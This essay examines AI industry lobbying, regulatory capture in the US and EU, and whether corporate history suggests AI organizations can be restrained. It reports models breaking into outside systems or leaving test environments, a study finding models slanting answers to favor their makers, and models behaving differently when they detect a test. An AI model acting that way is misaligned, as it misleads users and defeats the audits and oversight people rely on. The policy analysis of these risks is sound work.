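Congress has also considered replacing state laws with a federal one. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also have required developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue to publish plans for preventing catastrophes, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs a group that favors AI regulation, objected that the draft would turn what is now a minimum standard for state laws into a federal maximum.

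A federal law can be a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. Suppose a federal law gives companies 15 days to report an incident, while New York requires a report within 72 hours. A ceiling would override New York's deadline, while a floor would leave it in place and set a 15-day deadline in states that had none.

Obernolte and Trahan later introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was still pending in December 2026. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers regarding transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. It would not affect general laws, rules for people who use AI or protections for children. On November 19 Trahan called for the bill to set a minimum standard instead, so that stricter state laws would still apply. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its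 sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

### The European Union

European companies argued against strict rules as hard as American ones did. In late 2023, while negotiators were deciding whether the EU's AI Act should cover general-purpose models, Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha lobbied against binding rules for them. The governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. An expert told Wei and colleagues that companies also pushed for a broad exemption for open-source models and for a higher computing-power threshold, so that fewer models would count as advanced.

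The final act, which became law in 2024, imposed binding rules on general-purpose models despite the companies' objections, with additional rules for the most powerful models. The companies did win some concessions, including a partial exemption for open-source models.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the EU to postpone parts of its AI Act for two years. The European Commission at first refused, but in November it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring and lending, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and longer for AI built into some products. The EU later agreed to a delay. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes a wider "regulatory chill" in Europe and links it to a campaign to portray rules as an obstacle to progress.

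The companies asked for a delay and got one, but another reason for it was that the organizations writing the technical standards companies needed to comply were badly behind schedule. The delay also did little for frontier AI companies as developers, because the duties on general-purpose models had already taken effect in August 2025. It mostly helped companies that sell or use AI for the high-risk purposes.

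### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection the companies agreed to for frontier models. The companies are to monitor a model's abilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a committee of independent board members receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

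The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. The accord came after several companies had disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems or gone beyond their test environments. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls it Washington's answer to the most alarming AI safety failures so far. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

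Outside audits could be an improvement, but the experiment in Gujarat showed how unreliable they can be when companies choose and pay their auditors. An AI company could apparently keep its promise under the accord by hiring an auditor that it chose and could replace. The auditors' reports go to the company's board, so people outside the company might not learn about an unfavorable one.

It is too early to know whether the accord will delay legislation or lead to it. Its text says that writing the measures into law may eventually make sense. If Congress does this, companies will already have the staff and procedures to comply. If it doesn't, legislators who oppose regulation can cite the accord as a reason to do nothing.

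### Two opposite accusations

Critics accuse AI companies of two kinds of regulatory capture. One is entry-barrier capture, in which leading companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to get rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The other is corrosive capture, in which they use their money and access to prevent or weaken rules. People who make either accusation often have a stake in the matter, and a company can be guilty of both if it supports some rules and fights others.

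Sacks has made the first charge most forcefully. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner quotes him as saying that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering." The piece accuses the company of trying to shut out competitors by supporting new liability, disclosure rules and limits on chip exports. When Amodei opposed the ten-year moratorium, Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* argued that people should be skeptical whenever the head of an established firm asks for regulation. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* contends that lawmakers who lack expertise let AI companies write the rules. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks that "capture" is the wrong word because big companies originate the rules. Carpenter and Moss would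 still call that capture if the rules harmed the public, since their definition covers the writing of laws.

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage (Jeremy Kahn, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* 2026). Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a certain level, or apply only to the most advanced models.

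The laws mostly support him. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the June draft in Congress used the same figure. Suppose that complying with such a law costs $10 million a year. A start-up with $400 million in revenue would pay nothing, a company with $600 million would pay about 1.7 percent of its revenue, and one with $65 billion would pay about 0.015 percent. The threshold protects the smallest competitors, but the burden relative to revenue is heaviest for those just above it. But $10 million is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so the rule is unlikely to be what keeps a newcomer out.

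The exemptions leave part of the charge unanswered. Anthropic already publishes the kind of safety plan that SB 53 requires, so the law probably costs it less than it costs some of its large rivals. Limits on chip exports hurt Chinese competitors of any size. Anthropic defends these limits on national security grounds, and many officials with no stake in the company agree. But a policy can serve both the public and a company, so neither the benefit to Anthropic nor its sincerity settles whether a policy is good.

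There is more evidence for the second charge. Companies and investors opposed SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, lobbied to weaken or delay the EU's rules, supported a moratorium with no federal rules in exchange, and spent millions against a legislator who had written a safety law. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues also accuse governments of complicity. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed also worried more about weak rules than about entry barriers. Anthropic also asked for limits on enforcement under SB 1047, although it has supported more of the resulting laws than its main rivals have.

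In their defense, the companies say they object to bad rules and to having 50 different sets of state rules. Sacks adds that requiring a federal agency to approve models, which he calls "a DMV for AI", would create long queues and put the United States behind China. A company that operates in every state does have higher costs if the states disagree, and a delay like the one that protected Americans from thalidomide would also keep a useful product from people who need it. Kahn answers that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, but the comparison is weak because opening a restaurant doesn't cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

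OpenAI's record doesn't fit easily with either charge. In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, which would have been the clearest entry barrier anyone had proposed, though he wanted to spare small companies. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. If OpenAI had wanted licenses to keep out competitors, it would have had more reason to want them in 2025, when it had more competitors. It may have changed its mind about the risks or the remedy, or it may have supported licensing when the idea was popular and seemed unlikely to become law.

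The patchwork argument is easier to test, because a company that objects only to differing state laws should accept a strict national law that replaces them. If it supports preemption but fights every serious federal rule offered in exchange, it probably objects to the rules themselves. The ten-year moratorium didn't test this because it offered no federal rules, but the next version of the FRONTIER Act might.

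## What failed checks imply for highly capable AI organizations

People run the AI companies that lobbied over these laws, and an oil or drug executive from fifty years ago would recognize most of their methods. A company whose AI systems did most of its research and planning might be harder to restrain, and might even set off an intelligence explosion. Still, some people take comfort from the record of ordinary companies.

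### The argument from companies to AI

The comforting argument goes like this:

1. A company is a kind of intelligent agent. It pursues goals, and it can do things that none of its members could do alone.
2. Companies improve themselves. They spend profits on better staff, tools and methods, which bring in more profits to spend.
3. A great many companies have done this, and none has kept accelerating until nobody could control it.
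4. So an organization can keep improving itself without exploding.
5. An organization built around AI would also be an organization that improves itself, so it need not explode either.

The blog post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* counts an organization's computers as part of the organization. By that definition, a company that installs better software has already made itself a little smarter. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who applies the same reasoning to civilization. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) raises the related objection that the usual argument for an AI catastrophe proves too much, because it would also predict a catastrophe from companies.

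Companies are superhuman at only some things, however. In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because the engineers can divide the work. But if a company the size of Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it could have done little better than send its strongest player.

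The conclusion that an explosion isn't inevitable is also weaker than it sounds, because few people dispute it. To be reassured, we would need to know that an explosion is unlikely, which depends on whether the things that restrained companies would also restrain an AI organization.

### What held companies back

In December 2017, two science fiction writers compared companies to dangerous AI, and both thought restraint had to come from outside. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, wrote that companies lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea. He wrote that we therefore expect governments to oversee them, but that technology companies had largely escaped this oversight. He thought these companies shared "the lack of external controls" with the imaginary AIs that destroy the world.

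Stross, in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, called companies "very slow AIs" and regulators the main tool for stopping them from running amok. He said regulators fail when industries capture them or when technology changes so fast that their rules are obsolete on arrival. Companies also restrain one another, although a takeover does little to restrain the buyer. According to Stross, a typical company in the S&P 500 lasted 60 years in the 1950s and less than 20 by 2017, largely because companies take each other over.

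Chiang and Stross both doubted that superintelligent AI was a real threat. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He agreed that companies and AI may both pursue a goal while ignoring most of what people care about, but he didn't see how this made fears of AI absurd. He wrote that fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible. His point also counts against the comforting argument that AI would be as easy to restrain as a company, because a resemblance between the two can't show this.

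Yudkowsky describes internal and external limits on companies. A company consists almost entirely of people, and it can't redesign their brains or think faster than they do. Its attempts to improve its own thinking tend to end in bureaucracy. It also faces governments, public opinion, suppliers and rivals as large as itself. Its executives can go to prison for what they do on its behalf, while most of the profit goes to others.

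An AI system might not have the internal limits that large firms have. Arbital lists ways it could differ, including rewriting its own algorithms, running much faster than a human brain, and making copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. It would still need chips, electricity and time for experiments, and much of the disagreement about AI risk is over how much these needs would slow it down.

### How much the failures of regulators tell us

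Regulators have often failed, yet companies stayed within bounds, which seems to suggest that mainly internal limits restrained them. We can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to see how strongly the evidence supports this conclusion. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose that one of two things is true. Either internal limits are enough to stop any company from running away, or only outside checks prevent it. We start out thinking these are equally likely. We then learn that regulators failed n times and no company ran away. If outside checks were all that mattered, each failure would have given a company some chance, r, of running away. The probability that internal limits are enough is now

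P = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)ⁿ).

With 20 failures (n) and a 10 percent chance each time (r), (1 − r)ⁿ is about 0.12, and P rises from 50 to 89 percent. That would be fairly strong evidence for internal limits.

But the calculation treats the regulator as the only outside check. A company that captures its regulator still has to deal with rivals, courts, voters and the press. The tobacco companies did well in Congress for decades and then had to settle with state attorneys general. If these other checks would stop 19 of every 20 companies that would otherwise have run away after a regulator failed, r falls to 0.5 percent and P is only 53 percent, so we have learned almost nothing. We also learn almost nothing if the 20 failures aren't independent. If they all took place under the same courts and in the same markets, they may amount to a single test, and one test with a 10 percent chance of a runaway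 also gives 53 percent.

Another reason to think r is small is that most captured regulators weren't preventing growth. When the Federal Aviation Administration approved the 737 MAX, Boeing could sell an unsafe plane, but it didn't get better at improving itself. Firms that win protection also often want secure profits more than growth. The trucking companies that defended their licenses in 1971, for example, were trying to keep what they had. Because these firms weren't trying to escape limits on their growth, we can't learn much from them about what happens when a firm escapes such limits.

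Protection from rivals can make a company worse at improving. For nearly a century, the iron ore mines around the Great Lakes had no foreign competition in their local market. In the early 1980s, Brazilian producers offered to deliver ore to Chicago for much less. The economist James Schmitz found that after a decade of little change, the American and Canadian mines then doubled their output per worker in a few years, mostly by changing how people worked. The mines could have made these changes earlier but had no pressing reason to.

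So a firm that uses regulation to keep out competitors may be weakening both an outside check and its own drive to improve. Corrosive capture doesn't weaken that drive. A firm that gets rid of a safety rule still has to keep up with its rivals, and may feel more pressure to cut corners because they no longer have to follow the rule either. Most of the evidence about AI companies concerns corrosive capture.

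Governments may be a better test than companies of what happens when outside checks are weak. They are the most powerful human organizations, as *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* points out in a reply to Grace, and some have had very few outside checks. The Soviet Union had no independent courts, free press, opposition parties or serious competitors at home. It did enormous harm, but its growth slowed from the 1970s, and it didn't get steadily better at improving itself. This is better evidence for internal limits than any case of regulatory capture. However, the Soviet Union did have foreign rivals, and the lack of competition at home may have contributed to the slowdown.

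Suppose the evidence made us 89 percent confident that internal limits restrained companies. This would help with AI only if an AI organization had the same limits. If we put the chance of that at 50 percent, the probability that internal limits would restrain it is about 45 percent (0.89 × 0.5). If they didn't, we would depend on outside checks. The more we think human limits have restrained companies, the more it matters whether AI shares them.

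### What the firm knows, and what its models say

AI could weaken or strengthen the outside checks, partly by increasing or reducing the information asymmetry between companies and regulators. A frontier AI company sees its own test results first and can use a model internally before anyone outside has examined it. If its newest models are also the best at finding flaws in AI systems, that asymmetry grows. But an official can now ask an AI model to explain a technical document instead of asking the company's engineers.

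The official then has to trust the model, which may come from the company she is regulating. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether AI models play down bad news about their makers. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and used 25 kinds of prompt to have 21 of those companies' models discuss them. Other AI models graded how favorable the answers were. Some models are more favorable to every company, and some companies have milder scandals, so Finke and Casper measured whether a model's answers about its own maker were more favorable than expected, given its answers about other companies and other models' answers about its maker.

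| Company | Partiality of its models toward it |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek | 0.08 |
| Anthropic | 0.05 |
| OpenAI | 0.04 |
| Alibaba, Meta, Google | No significant effect |

A score of 1 would mean that a model was as favorable as possible about its maker and as unfavorable as possible about everyone else. In one of the most lopsided answers, xAI's Grok discussed a report that Grok had consulted Elon Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. It described this as "a transient reasoning quirk" and as no reason for the user to treat xAI differently.

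The effects are small, and their cause is unknown. A company might have trained its models to protect its reputation, either deliberately or by accident, for instance by training them on text written by its own employees. Or the models might have developed the habit without any specific action by their makers. Each of the four companies' newest model was its least partial, which could mean that the problem is fading or that newer models are better at recognizing a test.

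Without evidence of intent, a slant in an AI model's answers isn't capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. But a popular model can give the same slant to millions of people, including voters, journalists and legislators' staff, and none of them could detect it from their own conversations. Patent examiners' favoritism was just as hard to see in a single application.

### Cheap lobbying

Much of lobbying is skilled reading and writing, which AI makes cheaper. In 2023 the legal scholar John Nay had an OpenAI language model decide which bills in Congress mattered to particular companies and draft letters asking the sponsors for changes. It judged relevance a little better than always answering "irrelevant" would have, while the previous model did worse than that. Models have improved a great deal since then. Finke and Casper also cite research in which AI models persuaded people more successfully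 than human experts who had a financial incentive to do well.

Legislators may not notice whether a person or an AI wrote a letter. In a 2020 experiment, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 letters to more than 7,000 state legislators. Students had written some of the letters, and the language model GPT-3 had written the rest. Legislators replied to the GPT-3 letters almost as often as to the students' letters, with a gap of less than two percentage points.

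Officials had trouble with automated messages even before this. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that about 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that generated 8.5 million of them, and one college student who supported the rule generated 7.7 million. The volume probably didn't persuade anyone, but technical comments carry more weight, and companies can now produce many more of those.

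People outside large firms can use AI too. A small consumer group that could never afford a team of engineers may be able to use it to write a competent reply to an industry's study. A legislator's aide who can draft a technical bill with AI also has less need of a lobbyist's free help.

But cheaper analysis solves only half of the public's problem in Olson's theory. An AI assistant could tell a voter about a rule that costs her $2, but it still can't give her a selfish reason to help pay for a campaign against the rule. Contacts also don't get cheaper when expertise does. If every client can buy good analysis, a lobbyist who knows the right senator may become more valuable.

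### Speed and dependence

Stross cites the European requirement that websites warn visitors about cookies as a rule that came too late. By the time it appeared in 2011, companies already had other ways to track people. AI could make such delays worse, because the technology changes quickly and because AI systems may be able to act faster than officials can respond. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Ball (2025) notes that many proposed rules applied only to models above a certain size. These rules would have missed the first models trained to reason at length, even though those models were among the most capable. He would regulate companies instead of particular models, because companies change more slowly.

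Speed helps companies most when they can act without permission. If they need approval first, as Merrell did for thalidomide, a faster industry loses more from each month of delay, so it has more reason to pressure whoever grants the approval.

Governments may also become reluctant to restrain a company they rely on, as happened with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in early 2008. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. With four suppliers, the government can replace one that threatens to withdraw. This protection is weaker if all four object to the same rule, or if one gets far ahead of the others.

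### AI for the people doing the checking

Regulators can use AI too, and some evidence suggests it would help. Miyuki Hino, Elinor Benami and Nina Brooks estimated in 2018 that inspectors would find more than seven times as many violations among American water polluters if they used machine learning to pick the plants most likely to fail. The estimate fell to about twice as many when every plant had to keep some chance of an inspection and each state had to stay within its inspection budget. These estimates come from past records, so they don't show how polluters would respond once they knew how the system worked. Finding more violations may also achieve little without penalties, as in Gujarat.

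Ball doubts that government agencies will keep up. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces limits on exports of AI chips to China has support from both parties, but he says it lacks the money it needs and still uses outdated computer systems. This is a reason to expect AI to help companies before it helps agencies, though the problem is partly funding, which Congress could increase. Agencies that adopt AI will probably buy it from the companies they regulate. Finke and Casper advise journalists and researchers to use models from more than one company for politically sensitive work, and the same advice would make sense for regulators.

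### Whether people keep their leverage

The other checks could weaken along with regulators. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people might lose control even if no AI system seizes power. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do most of what these people do, organizations will have less reason to listen to them. Organizations that rely on AI may also grow richer and use their wealth to change the law, which would make it harder for people to push back.

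This is a serious problem for the comforting argument. The invented calculation assumed that rivals, courts and voters would stop 19 of 20 companies that got past a regulator. If AI weakens several of these checks at once, we can't infer much from past cases in which one check made up for another. The evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' view is mostly indirect. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens' taxes less, and many of them are undemocratic, but researchers disagree about how much of this is due to oil. Citizens in a democracy would also still have their votes, even if nobody needed their work.

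Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much more optimistic in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations, laws and habits change slowly. People would have time to adapt, and more of their work would be supervising AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also think intelligence is different from power, so a company with a brilliant model wouldn't automatically control anything. They worry that strict limits on who may develop AI would concentrate it in a few hands, and would rather make society more resilient by spreading defenses widely.

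Their argument is strongest where mistakes can do serious harm and rules are strict, as in hospitals. AI has spread much faster in writing. Finke and Casper cite an estimate that by early 2026, more than 60 percent of papers from one management journal were over 15 percent AI-generated. An AI company can also use its own models in its research without waiting for customers or regulators to accept them. Slow adoption elsewhere would therefore give the public time to respond to changes in most jobs, but might not slow the company whose self-improvement people fear.

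### Oversight that allows for capture

Ball thinks the danger of capture is a reason not to create a central AI regulator. He expects AI companies to influence its rules, but observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. He also worries that lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, who may all lose business to AI, could each press the regulator to protect them, for example by requiring a licensed professional to review an AI system's work. Stigler examined similar requests in his study of occupational licensing.

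Ball instead proposes that several private bodies certify AI developers, with the government authorizing and overseeing those bodies. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. The private bodies would compete on cost, methods and standards, and Ball thinks they would adopt new technology faster than a government agency.

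Countrywide's change of regulators showed what can go wrong when firms choose their overseers. Ball's plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but government officials would have to enforce them, and an industry could pressure those officials. The plan also replaces part of the check that lawsuits provide with certification, so victims of a customer's misuse might be unable to sue the developer even if its certifier turned out to be lax. Ball considers lawsuits a poor check on AI development, partly because only about half of the money awarded in such cases reaches the victims.

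*Law Proofing the Future*, by the law professor Dickinson (2026), proposes relying more on courts and mostly leaving AI to general laws on fraud, contracts and injuries. He argues that large technology companies tend to shape any rules written specially for them, and that agencies are too slow to update those rules. His approach would help against entry-barrier capture, in which firms seek rules that keep out competitors, but AI companies have fought rules more often than they have asked for them. Courts also work best when an injured person can show who caused the harm, which was nearly impossible with leaded gasoline.

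The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested less drastic measures: more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for AI research, stricter disclosure and ethics rules, and better access to officials for people outside the industry. These would directly address the information problem, and there is some reason to think governments can hire the people they need. Ball himself says the British and American AI safety institutes recruited able staff despite government pay and slow hiring.

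Auditing is the easiest part to improve using existing evidence. Governments could assign auditors at random and repeat tests, as in the Gujarat trial, instead of letting companies choose their auditors, as the White House accord apparently does. This would be harder with frontier models than with factory chimneys, because few organizations can test such models well and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Random assignment is also less useful when there are few auditors, since each will soon have worked with every company and may hope for a job at one of them.
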